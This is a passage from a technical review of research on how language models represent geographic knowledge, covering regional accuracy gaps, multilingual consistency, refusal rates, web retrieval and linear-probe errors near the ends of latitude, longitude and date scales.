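| Asia | 1.4 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| Europe | 1.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| North America | 2.0 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 17.0 |
| Oceania | 3.9 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 17.1 |
| South America | 1.2 | 9.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 18.5 |

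The best model, the smaller Llama 3, named the right country for two-thirds of the European points and one-sixth of the African ones. Country size does not explain this, because European countries are mostly smaller and should be easier to confuse with their neighbours. The model put 79% of the African points on the right continent, so it could often locate them roughly but not precisely. Its most frequent answers overall were South Africa and Mozambique. A model that defaults to a few familiar countries will get the continent right much more often than the country.

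Some of the gap may come from the choice of points. A random point in Europe is usually near a town whose coordinates appear somewhere in text, while many random points in Africa are in the Sahara. A test with points near towns of similar size would be fairer. The larger Llama 3 did worse than the smaller one, but Stillman and Kruspe ran it in compressed form to save memory. Decoupes and Guille found that strong compression harms geographic accuracy, so this result is not good evidence about the effect of size.

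In an informal online experiment in 2025, someone drew world maps by giving a model the coordinates of one point at a time and telling it to answer only *Land* or *Water*. The shade of each point shows how much more probable *Land* was than *Water* as the model's answer. Most of the maps have a point every 2°, which takes 16,200 questions per model.

In the Qwen 2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, labelled every location as land. At 7 billion parameters, large smooth blobs appeared roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and larger models gave the continents more recognisable outlines. The blobs suggest that the models fill in the areas between the points they have learned, because merely memorising coordinates from text would probably produce specks of land around well-known cities. The blobs also fit the theoretical prediction that a model learns the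 broad features of a map before the details.

However, the questions contain no place names, so the maps may show more about how models handle numbers than about what they have learned about towns. One of the Qwen maps has a cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number, a pattern with no geographical meaning. The version of Qwen trained further for programming drew a much worse map than the ordinary version, so a poor map doesn't necessarily mean that the model never learned the geography.

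The experimenter compared the maps by eye and deliberately did not score them. One viewer noticed that many models drew New Zealand as a separate landmass but attached Madagascar to Africa. Such impressions are hard to turn into a comparison of regions. A score would also need care, because a model that always answered *Water* would be right about 71% of the time, the share of the Earth that water covers. Accuracy along each region's coasts would be more informative, because a model with only some idea of Africa's shape can easily get the interior of Chad right.

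### The same questions about every country

ListQA asked different questions about different continents. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) avoided this by asking for the same 11 World Bank statistics for every country with data, about 200 countries per statistic. The statistics include population, GDP, unemployment, maternal mortality, access to electricity and carbon dioxide emissions per person. *WorldBench* put the resulting 2,225 questions to each of 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and several versions of Llama-2.

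Each prompt told the model to reply with only a number and gave an example answer for Switzerland. A program then extracted the number and compared it with the World Bank's average for the last three years. For an answer $a$ and a true value $b$, the error is

$$\text{error} = \frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a country's unemployment rate is 5% and the model answers 8%, the error is 3/8, or 0.375. Answers of 10% and 2.5% both have an error of 0.5, and an answer of 50% has an error of 0.9. The error never exceeds 1, so a few very inaccurate answers cannot dominate an average.

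The mean error over all models and statistics was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times the North American figure. The error cannot exceed 1, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. An answer that is 46% too high has an error of 0.316, and one that is 86% too high has an error of 0.461.

Moayeri and colleagues also report medians for 19 of the models, leaving out GPT-4 to save money.

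| World Bank group | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.325 | 0.190 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.331 | 0.227 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.390 | 0.326 |
| South Asia | 0.425 | 0.363 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.429 | 0.373 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 0.439 | 0.394 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| High-income countries | 0.356 | 0.250 |
| Low-income countries | 0.497 | 0.498 |

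The median error for sub-Saharan Africa is 2.4 times that for North America. The World Bank's North America includes only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, and Bermuda's large errors raise its mean. East Asia and Pacific ranks second from last even though it includes China and Japan, probably because each small Pacific island state counts as much as either of them.

Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest error in 75% of the models, and the low-income group had the largest error of the four income groups in 90%. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income.

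It is less clear that the errors follow corpus coverage. The number of times a corpus mentions a country correlates with its GDP at about 0.8, but Moayeri and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between GDP and error. For population it was −0.14, and for GDP per employed person −0.40. These correlations are weak partly because of the method. Each figure averages correlations for a single model and a single statistic, which are noisy, and a few giant economies strongly influence any correlation with total GDP. The World Bank's tables, which were probably in the training text of many models, have rows for both Chad and Canada. If coverage explains the gap, it is presumably because other texts repeat Canada's figures far more often.

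### How much of the gap is a gap in knowledge?

Some of the statistics are easy to guess for rich countries. Nearly everyone there has electricity, so a model that always answers 100% will have an error of about 0 for Canada and 0.88 for a country where the true figure is 12%. But Moayeri and colleagues identify carbon dioxide emissions, the share of renewable energy, and unemployment as the statistics driving the gaps, not electricity.

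Emissions have a different problem, because the same absolute error produces a larger relative error when the true value is small. An answer that is 0.2 tonnes per person too high has an error of 0.01 if the true value is 15 tonnes and 0.67 if it is 0.1 tonnes. This raises the error for poor countries on emissions and for rich countries on maternal mortality, since their values are low. The regions ranked in much the same order for most of the 11 statistics, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap. One could check by comparing the models in each region with a simple program that gives the same answer for every country.

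A newer test shows how much guessable answers might affect accuracy. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked four large open models for 18 statistics about AI, such as numbers of patents and laws, and counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the true value. The models got 35.1% right for Africa, their best region, and 24.4% for Europe. All four were more accurate on the Global South than on the Global North.

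This probably does not mean that the models have learned more about Africa. Many countries have passed no laws on AI, so zero is a good guess, especially for a small or poor country. On the electricity question, by contrast, guessing works better for rich countries. Some of the hardest statistics, such as the computing power used to train AI models, exist for only about two dozen countries, and figures on security breaches come almost entirely from European and other rich countries. Hung still found fewer wrong numbers for Africa than for Europe after adjusting for the theme of the question, but did not adjust for how often the true value is zero.

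The example country in the WorldBench prompt seems to have had a large effect. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on the open models, replacing Switzerland with Colombia and then Mali.

| Example country | Mean error, high-income countries | Mean error, low-income countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.382 | 0.537 | 0.155 |
| Colombia | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.129 |
| Mali | 0.412 | 0.479 | 0.067 |

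The paper describes the gap as slightly smaller with Mali as the example, but the mean gap fell by more than half. The medians show a similar drop, from 0.265 to 0.126. This is probably because a model with little idea of the answer stays close to the number in the example, and Swiss values are a good starting point for other rich countries but a bad one for Niger. The effect resembles shrinkage, but towards the example instead of an average. A good part of the original gap for these models therefore came from the prompt, though some of it remained even when the example favoured poor countries.

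The official figures may also be less certain for poorer countries, where surveys are rarer and agencies may publish different estimates. If one agency puts unemployment at 4% and another at 8%, a model that repeats the first figure has a relative error of 0.5 against the second. Moayeri and colleagues found that the World Bank's values differ by an average of 5.6% depending on the year chosen, from 0.6% for agricultural land to 10.3% for women in parliament. This is small compared with the gap between regions, but they did not calculate it separately for rich and poor countries, and their check does not cover disagreement between agencies.

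Moayeri and colleagues dropped the 11.1% of replies from which their program could not extract a number. In a sample of these replies, 85% had no usable answer because the model declined to give one or produced nonsense. If models declined more often for poor countries, the published gap in error between regions would be too small. Suppose models answered 95% of the questions about North America and 80% of those about sub-Saharan Africa. If each missing answer counted as an error of 1, the mean errors would rise to 0.35 and 0.57, and the gap would grow from 0.15 to 0.22. The published results do not show how the missing answers were spread across regions.

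### Asking for ratings instead of figures

In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate locations from 0.0 to 9.9 on quantities such as population density, infant mortality and rainfall. The prompt gave each location's coordinates, its address and the names of nearby places. They compared the order of the ratings with the order of the true values, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical. Comparing orders avoids the problems with small values and units.

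| | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Population density | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Night-time light | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Average temperature | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Annual rainfall | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The models shared some regional errors, which Manvi and colleagues call systematic but not severe. The models ranked places in Africa and India too low for population density, and places in South and Southeast Asia too low for infant mortality. In poorer regions generally, they overestimated how much of the land was built up.

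When asked directly, the same models could give population figures for the places they had ranked too low. As in the work of Calderon and colleagues, a model can hold a fact but fail to use it when the question takes another form. The prompts may also have contributed to the low rankings. They listed the ten nearest named places with their distances, so places in rural Africa would have looked emptier than they are if the underlying map had fewer names there.

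### Wrong answers and refusals

A wrong number can mislead a user, while a refusal at least shows that they need to look elsewhere. Most of these tests do not report wrong numbers and refusals separately for each region.

Models rarely refuse when a question asks for a figure. In the test of AI statistics, Hung found that 71.8% of replies were wrong numbers and fewer than 0.1% were refusals, even though the prompt asked for a number only if the model had the information. Stillman and Kruspe told their models to answer "not available" when they could not identify a country, but missing and invalid answers together stayed below 2%. The smaller Llama 3 therefore misplaced most of the African points without indicating uncertainty. Moayeri and colleagues found that the 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank as a source were no more accurate than the others, with a mean error of 0.465.

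Refusals were much more common in an earlier test. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for eight statistics about AI in each of 213 countries and territories. The model said it did not have the data in 44.0% of replies and gave a number or fact, which Hung did not check, in 11.4%. Most of the rest discussed the country in general terms. But the questions were about 2025, after the model's training data ended, so declining to answer was usually the right response.

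The refusal counts do not establish that models are more likely to refuse questions about poorer countries. Ten of the 30 countries with the most refusals are in sub-Saharan Africa, only slightly more than expected by chance, since the region has nearly a quarter of the countries in the test. The list also includes Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia. Angola is among both the 30 countries with the most refusals and the 20 with the most numerical answers, which is possible because each country had only eight questions.

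How refusals are scored can affect a comparison of regions. Moayeri and colleagues dropped them, which makes a model look more accurate if it declines the hard questions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave no credit for declining, so a model that declines to give an African list scores the same as one that gives only made-up items. It would be better to report, for each region, both the share of questions answered and the error on those answers.

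### Does web search repair the gaps?

One of the 20 models that Moayeri and colleagues tested, a version of Cohere's Command, retrieved web pages before answering, so it could look up statistics instead of recalling them. Its mean error was 0.231, compared with 0.416 for the same model without retrieval. The gap between the income groups with the smallest and largest errors fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about the same as between randomly chosen groups of countries. The gap between the best and worst regions was still at least 0.1, as it was for every model they tested.

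National statistics are a favourable case for retrieval because the World Bank publishes them in the same form for rich and poor countries. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran made the task even easier by giving nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Scores rose by 34 to 65 points. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 went from 16.0 to 80.5 and overtook GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had both beaten it without the page. Most of the errors made without the page therefore came from facts the models lacked or failed to recall, and models could usually use the right page when given it. The experiment does not show whether they would have found the page themselves, or whether the gains were as large for Africa as for North America.

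Good pages may be harder to find for some countries than for others. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, sent questions about 1,901 news events in nine Latin American countries to three search engines and four models with web search. For users searching from the country in its own language, the search engines returned 41.3% domestic news sources on average. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Most of the models were small or older, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so newer systems may behave differently.

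Kerche and colleagues measured where the sources came from but did not check whether the answers were right. A foreign newspaper can report an event correctly, and a town's coordinates are the same in a Peruvian database as in an American one. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, whom they cite, did measure accuracy, and found that Google search only slightly improved that of Google's Gemini model on tests of cultural knowledge.

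The share of domestic sources also tended to be lower in countries with fewer registered websites. A search tool depends on the web, which covers places about as unevenly as the training text does. Search should therefore help most with facts published for every country, such as population or GDP. It may help much less with a small town that few pages mention, also the kind of place a model is least likely to have learned about in training.

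## Text and questions in languages other than English

A town that few English pages mention may appear daily in Bengali or Portuguese local news. Whether that coverage improves a recovered map depends on three separate conditions. Text in the other language must contain the same kind of geographic pattern as English text. The model must be able to recall a fact it learned in one language when the place's name appears in another. And the local text must contain information about local places that English text lacks.

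### Maps from Chinese and Arabic books

Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, applied the method of the earlier American newspaper study to Chinese and Arabic. Their Chinese corpus was 86 megabytes from 165 books, more than half of it history and philosophy. The Arabic corpus was 72 megabytes of books and news, mostly history and fiction. They again laid out 50 large cities in each region by the similarity of their contexts, though errors in the calculation removed two of the Chinese cities.

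| Correlation | China | Middle East |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered layout with the real map | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| First dimension with latitude | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Second dimension with longitude | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Frequency of the name with population | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Randomly pairing the positions gave an average score of 0.13 for the whole layout. The American newspapers had given scores of 0.28 to 0.53, so the method works at least as well in two languages with different scripts and grammars. The scores can't be used to rank the languages, because the cities and the kinds of text also differed.

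The published positions show what the Arabic map gets right. All 19 Iranian cities have positive values on the second dimension, and all the other cities have negative ones. Among the Iranian cities alone, the correlation between this dimension and longitude works out to about −0.06. The longitude score therefore comes largely from separating Iran from its western neighbours, much as the Llama-2 probe found the right country but ordered its towns badly. (The paper describes the cities as lying in nine Arabic-speaking countries, including Egypt and Yemen. Its table has none from those two and many from Iran and Saudi Arabia.)

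The Chinese score may be too low because the table of reference coordinates contains mistakes. It puts Rongcheng, a port in the northern province of Shandong, about 1,600 km away in Guangdong, which has a district with the same name in Latin letters. The layout recovered from text correctly puts Rongcheng in Shandong, almost on top of Qingdao, another port in the province. The table also lists Suzhou twice, once with the coordinates of Xuzhou.

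All the Chinese cities had more than a million people, so the study does not show whether Chinese text can be used to locate small towns. Larger cities also appeared more often in both corpora, which suggests that small towns get little coverage in these languages too.

### The same fact in twelve languages

A model trained on many languages could learn a separate map from each or one shared map. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) provides evidence of sharing, finding that facts in different languages occupy roughly the same regions of a model's activations and that these regions lie closest to English. If the map were perfectly shared, the language of a question would not affect the answer.

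Language makes a large difference in practice. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about geography, biography, creative works and organisations in 12 languages, and used them to test two models with about 7 billion parameters each. OLMo-2 learned mainly from English, and Qwen 2.5 learned from many languages.

| | OLMo-2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nine high-resource languages | 46.7% | 54.2% |
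| Average accuracy, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili | 37.5% | 42.3% |
| Facts answered correctly in all 12 languages | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Facts answered wrongly in all 12 languages | 1.5% | 1.7% |

High-resource languages are those with plenty of training text, here including Arabic, Chinese and Russian as well as English. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. In the three low-resource languages, each model's margin over guessing was a little under 60% of its margin in the other nine.

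The last two rows are harder to interpret. A model that answered correctly 90% of the time in each language, with independent errors, would get only 28% of facts right in all 12. A model that guessed at random, independently in each language, would still get 97% of facts right in at least one. The small share of facts answered wrongly in every language is therefore not evidence that the models had learned nearly all the facts.

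Additional training gives better evidence that some knowledge was present but hard to retrieve. Von Rad and colleagues trained Qwen further with a reward for answering the same question correctly in every language. They then tested it on open questions from another dataset, after removing facts that overlapped with the training set. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 57.1% in seven of the training languages, and from 35.8% to 44.0% in ten languages not used in the extra training. The extra training had not taught these facts, so Qwen had probably learned many of them already, although some of the gain may come from following the answer format better.

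### When the name fails but the knowledge is there

The problem is often the name of the place or person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages, then repeated the questions with the English name added next to the local one. For example, they added *France* next to the Japanese word for it in a Japanese question about the country's capital, which identifies the country without giving the answer.

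Average accuracy rose from 43% to 56% for OLMo-2 (13 billion parameters), from 71% to 76% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and from 73% to 76% for Gemma 3 (12 billion). The gains were especially large for non-Latin scripts such as Cyrillic, Arabic and Chinese. Models also tended to answer more consistently across a pair of languages when they translated names well between them, with correlations above 0.7. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, also found that consistency varied with script and language family.

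Script matters partly because of how models split words. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge sequences that occur often. The name *Dhaka* takes five bytes in Latin letters and twelve in Bengali script. Unless the training text contained enough Bengali for the tokenizer to merge those bytes, the Bengali name is split into more fragments, which the model has to combine before it can recall anything about the city. Languages that share a script also share many names. *Berlin* is spelled the same in English, German and French, but its Russian spelling has no bytes in common with the Latin one.

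Grammar can also split a name's mentions across several spellings. *Warszawa*, the Polish name for Warsaw, becomes *Warszawy* or *Warszawie* depending on its role in the sentence. A method that learns one static embedding per spelling treats these as separate words and does not pool their mentions. If 600 mentions of a town are spread evenly over six forms, each embedding is based on only 100, and the relative error in its counts is about 2.4 times as large as it would be with all 600.

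Place names also vary with the writer's language and spelling. Venice is *Venezia* in Italian, and many Arabic town names have several common spellings in Latin letters. *Exploiting multilingual nomenclatures and language-independent text features as an interlingua* notes that the name of the Croatian city Split is easily confused with an ordinary word in English text but not in German. Training on many languages does not necessarily solve these problems. *Where on Earth Do Users Say They Are?* (2024) matched users' place names, typed in various scripts and informal spellings, to real locations, and an English-trained model did better than a multilingual one.

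Scoring can also count a correct answer as an error. A model asked in Persian for the year of an event in 2019 might answer 1398, the year in the Iranian calendar, and a program that compares this with 2019 would record an error of 621 years. Some questions, such as when a film came out, also have different correct answers in different places. *XLQA* (2025), which tests eight languages, marks these questions separately so that a local answer does not count as an inconsistency.

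### Coordinates are almost untested outside English

Nearly all the evidence on consistency comes from questions answered with a word or a name. Work on coordinates has relied on English. Barenholtz took the entity vectors from English Wikipedia, and Decoupes and colleagues used English city names even with multilingual models. Godey and colleagues put each place name into the English question "Where is X in the world?", so the weak scores of the multilingual models XLM-R and mGPT do not measure how well either would place a town under its local name. There appear to be no published probes of coordinates that use names in a low-resource language, such as Hausa or Khmer.

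Researchers could run this test on the places they already use. They would fit a probe to the English names, then apply it to the Bengali names of held-out places. If the errors are similar to those for English names, the model has one map that works for both languages. If the errors are much larger, researchers would fit a second probe to Bengali names. If that probe succeeds, the model has the locations but encodes them differently for Bengali. If it also fails, either the model never learned the locations or it does not retrieve them from the Bengali names.

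Some studies probe spatial reasoning in other languages, but they use invented scenes. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) uses constructed tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic, and *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) uses descriptions of physical scenes in eight languages. A model could do well on both without having learned where any real town is.

*Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) reports a rare test of real coordinates outside English, using Spanish descriptions of localities in Mexico. After further training on such descriptions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a median error of 0.89 km. It placed 76% of the Mexican localities within 10 km, compared with 85% in New York and 70% in New Zealand, so Spanish was no great obstacle. But the model was given detailed descriptions and trained on many local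 examples, so its accuracy does not measure what it had learned about Mexico from ordinary text.

### Local questions in the local language

If models learn about local places from text in the local language, they might answer questions about those places more accurately in that language. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, tested this with 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from popular pages in their own Wikipedia edition, leaving out globally famous topics. People then translated the non-English questions into English.

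The strongest models, from 2024 and early 2025, answered about 34% of the original questions correctly. On average, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 6.1 percentage points more accurate in the local language than in English, the largest Llama 3.1 was 6.4 points more accurate, and GPT-4o was 3.1 points more accurate. Of the questions they answered correctly in at least one language, even the best models answered fewer than half correctly in both. Answers had to match an accepted spelling exactly, which could penalise English versions of local names, but scores that gave partial credit showed no new patterns.

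Hindi, Bengali and Urdu were exceptions. When Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the sets of questions from easiest to hardest, translation into English moved the Bengali set from 26th to 4th, the Urdu set from 26th to 12th and the Hindi set from 14th to 5th. Accuracy on the Hindi set was also higher in English. The models had evidently learned many of these facts, but their weak command of the languages lowered their accuracy. South Asia's large English-language press may have given them a second source for local facts, which a country with little local writing in English would lack.

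Averaged over all models, the local language had the same 1.6-point advantage on more visited and less visited Wikipedia pages, although average accuracy fell from 24% on the more visited pages to 21% on the less visited ones. Even the less visited pages came from the 6,000 most popular in each language, so villages and minor officials are probably absent from both groups.

These results fit the idea that models learn local facts from local text and fail to carry them over to English. They do not prove it, because the developers of most of these models do not disclose what the training text contained. *ECLeKTic* (2025) comes closer to proof by using Wikipedia to find facts documented in only some of 12 languages. *CUS-QA* (2025) summarises the result as models struggling to answer in other languages even when they can answer in the source language.

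Language can also affect a model's answer when the model looks it up. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models pairs of documents with conflicting information about a fact. The models tended to give the answer from the document in the same language as the question.

### Everyday knowledge in six European languages

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (July 2026), Mosolova and Seddah tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 3,300 quiz questions in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. Average accuracy ranged from 51% in English and French to 45% in Dutch, so the differences between these well-resourced languages were fairly small.

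On average, a model answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. That figure overstates the failure to share knowledge across languages, because each question had four options, and a model guessing independently in each language would get mixed results on 82% of questions. Stronger evidence of this failure comes from 181 questions (5.5% of the total) that at least ten models answered correctly in English but wrongly in three or more other languages.

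Training on a language helped with questions in that language. LLaMmlein, a model trained only on German, scored 46% in German and 36% to 43% in the other languages. The questions were the same in every language, so the higher German score does not show that German text gave the model better knowledge of German places.

Mosolova and Seddah broke down accuracy by continent only for a larger set of 8,640 French questions. A language model assigned the continents, and the table groups the tested models by where their developers are based.

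| Questions about | Number | 16 European models | 4 Asian models | 10 North American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 341 | 57% | 52% | 61% |
| North America | 1,955 | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| Asia | 690 | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| South America | 198 | 56% | 47% | 57% |
| Australia | 66 | 55% | 47% | 57% |
| Europe | 4,288 | 52% | 44% | 53% |

Every group did worst on Europe, the continent with the most text, and best or equal best on Africa. This is probably because of the choice of questions. The questions about Africa include famous cities and ancient Egypt, while those about Europe include Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. *Cities of the world* was among the six easiest topics for the models and *Cheeses of France* among the six hardest. The table is therefore not evidence that models know African places better than European ones. A fair comparison would need questions about equally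 obscure subjects on each continent.

Multilingual training may shift a model's knowledge towards regions that English text covers poorly. Decoupes and colleagues found that multilingual versions of older models did better on African and Asian countries but worse on English-speaking ones. On the larger set of cities, the English versions did better overall. A small model trained on a hundred languages may have less capacity for each place, which would offset some of the benefit of more varied text. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the local languages from that of other differences between the models.

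### English from different countries

Local text can also be in English, which varies between cities such as Manila and Chicago. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) measured how well two model families, OPT and BLOOM, predict English tweets from 927 urban areas in 130 countries. To keep the topics similar, the study grouped the tweets into samples of 250, with one tweet for each of 250 common words such as *home* and *school*.

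Their measure was perplexity, which depends on the probability $p$ that a model gives to each token $t_i$ after reading the tokens before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. The table gives national averages, rescaled so that 0 is the average over all samples and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Negative values mean a better fit than average.

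| | OPT, 2.7 billion | BLOOM, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| France | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |

The two families were trained on different text, but their results for the same places were closely correlated, mostly at just under 0.9. The fit had no clear relationship with a country's population, its GDP per person, or the amount of international air travel to each city. Counts of place names in text, by contrast, follow GDP closely.

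Perplexity measures how well a model fits the way people write, which is separate from whether it can place their towns on a map. Tweets from Manila may be hard to predict because they contain Tagalog words or local slang, even if the model has learned exactly where Manila is. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar place names could also raise perplexity, but the measure cannot separate these causes. BLOOM fits English tweets from Mongolia better than those from Australia, but this is little reason to think it locates Mongolian towns more accurately.

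## The ends of the scale: map edges, early dates and extreme magnitudes

A place or person can be hard to locate because of its position on the scale, even if there is plenty of text about it. We can expect larger errors at the ends because of shrinkage and because values there lack neighbours on one side. But the measurement method causes some of the errors at the ends, and these would appear even if the model encoded every value perfectly.

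### The compression to expect from any imperfect probe

A probe fitted by least squares gives predictions that are less spread out than the true values unless it predicts perfectly. Its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, so the line that relates the average prediction $\hat{y}$ to the true value $y$ has the slope

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\text{Var}(y)} = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{y})}{\text{Var}(y)} = R^2$$

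This is exact for an unpenalized probe on the names it was fitted to, and roughly true for a ridge probe on similar held-out names. We can therefore estimate the average error at the ends from a published R². The table does this for historical figures' year of death, using R² values from Barenholtz and assuming a mean of about 1400.

| Read from | R² | Average prediction for deaths in 30 BC | Average prediction for deaths in 2000 |
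|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | AD 685 | 1700 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.70 | AD 400 | 1820 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.78 | AD 285 | 1868 |

By this estimate, the Llama-2 probe dates people who died in Cleopatra's time about three centuries too late on average, even if their activations are as informative as everyone else's. For latitude, where R² is 0.88, the prediction for a place at 35° south would be about 8° too far north if the mean is 30° north. Europe is closer to that mean than Argentina is, which fits Godey and colleagues' finding that errors were smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America.

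Sorting the names by predicted value instead of true value can show whether the ends of the scale have a problem beyond ordinary compression. Compression disappears under this sorting because a well-fitted linear probe is right on average at every predicted value. If the people whom a probe dates to around 100 BC actually died around 400 BC on average, the relation between activations and dates must bend near that end, and a linear probe cannot follow the bend.

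### Where longitude breaks

Fiji lies at about 178° east and Samoa at about 172° west. They are only 10° of longitude apart, but the numbers 178 and −172 differ by 350. The two countries' names appear in similar contexts, so their activations should be similar, and a linear probe gives similar outputs for similar activations. The probe therefore can't get both longitudes right unless it amplifies some small difference between the activations. If it can't distinguish the two countries at all, the guess with the smallest squared error is near 0°, the longitude of London.

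The wave theory of Karkada and colleagues provides a way to calculate the damage on an evenly filled scale that wraps round. The error comes from the shorter waves that the probe leaves out. For longitude $\theta$ in degrees, a probe that uses the first $K$ waves predicts

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{360}{\pi} \sum_{n=1}^{K} \frac{(-1)^{n+1}}{n} \sin(n\theta)$$

With four waves, the probe predicts 76° east for a place at 90° east, which is tolerable. But it places Fiji at 16° east, the longitude of central Africa, and Samoa at 62° west, the longitude of eastern Canada. With ten waves, it still places Fiji at 40° east and Samoa at 141° west. The model in this example encodes longitude perfectly as a circle, so the whole error comes from using a linear probe to predict a number that jumps from 180° to −180° at the antimeridian.

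Few places lie close enough to the 180° line for this to matter. They include Fiji, Tonga, Samoa, Tuvalu, parts of Kiribati and the eastern tip of Russia. But each can have a large effect on R² because the errors are squared. If longitudes have a standard deviation of 80°, an error of 350° for one place in a thousand lowers R² by about 0.02.

The break probably explains little of the very large longitude errors that Barenholtz found when Oceania was missing from the probe's training. The median error was 168° for GloVe, 176° for Word2Vec, 181° for Pythia and 148° for Llama-2. Two places can never be more than 180° of longitude apart, so Barenholtz must have subtracted the longitudes without allowing for the wrap. Correcting this would change little for Australia, which probably accounts for a large share of the places. For example, an error of 148° moves Sydney from 151° east to about 3°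 east, and those longitudes are still 148° apart after allowing for the wrap.

A likelier cause is the vocabulary that Oceania shares with other regions. Australia and New Zealand probably contribute much of the association between British spellings and eastern places. Without them, the places with British spellings include many in Britain, at around 0° longitude.

Researchers can avoid the break by having the probe predict a position on a globe instead of a longitude. For latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\theta$, the position is

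$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\ \cos\varphi\sin\theta,\ \sin\varphi)$$

Fiji becomes roughly (−0.95, 0.03, −0.31) and Samoa (−0.96, −0.14, −0.24). These points are close together, as the islands are on the globe. *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2023) describes this conversion as a popular alternative to raw coordinates for models that take locations as input. It also lists a version that uses the sine and cosine of each coordinate.

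Some models of that kind do contain a break. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) tested programs that turn coordinates into vectors, for tasks such as finding where a photograph was taken. One of them, GeoCLIP, gave points just on either side of the 180° line vectors between 1.04 and 1.30 apart, on a scale where the maximum is 2. In SINR and SatCLIP, the vectors change smoothly across the line. A language model learns about Fiji mostly from words, so it should be less likely to develop such a break.

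### Do language models encode longitude as a circle?

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues test whether embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector, represent longitude as a loop. They build an axis without fitting a probe, by choosing a few pairs of places at opposite ends of a scale and adding up the differences between the vectors in each pair. A place's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the axis.

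For well-known places worldwide, the scores correlated with longitude at 0.94 and with latitude at 0.80. Feuerstein and colleagues then divided cities into three arcs and gave each arc its own axis. Kendall's τ compares the order of the scores with the true order. It is 1 when every pair is in the right order and 0 for a random order.

| Arc | Kendall's τ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.79 | 0.79 |
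| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan, across the 180° line | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the good score on the third arc may reflect a circular representation of longitude. The evidence for this is weak. The third arc is mostly Pacific Ocean, with cities in Australia, New Zealand and eastern Asia at one end and cities in the Americas at the other. An axis that only separated these two groups would put most pairs in the right order. The strings also named each city's country. Feuerstein and colleagues are working on a circular version of the test.

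Their world map cannot show how accurate the scores are at the ends of the scale. They stretched the scores to fill the range of the true coordinates, so the most extreme scores always land at the edges of the map. They also added the Svalbard seed vault and the Golden Gate Bridge to the data as extreme points for the method.

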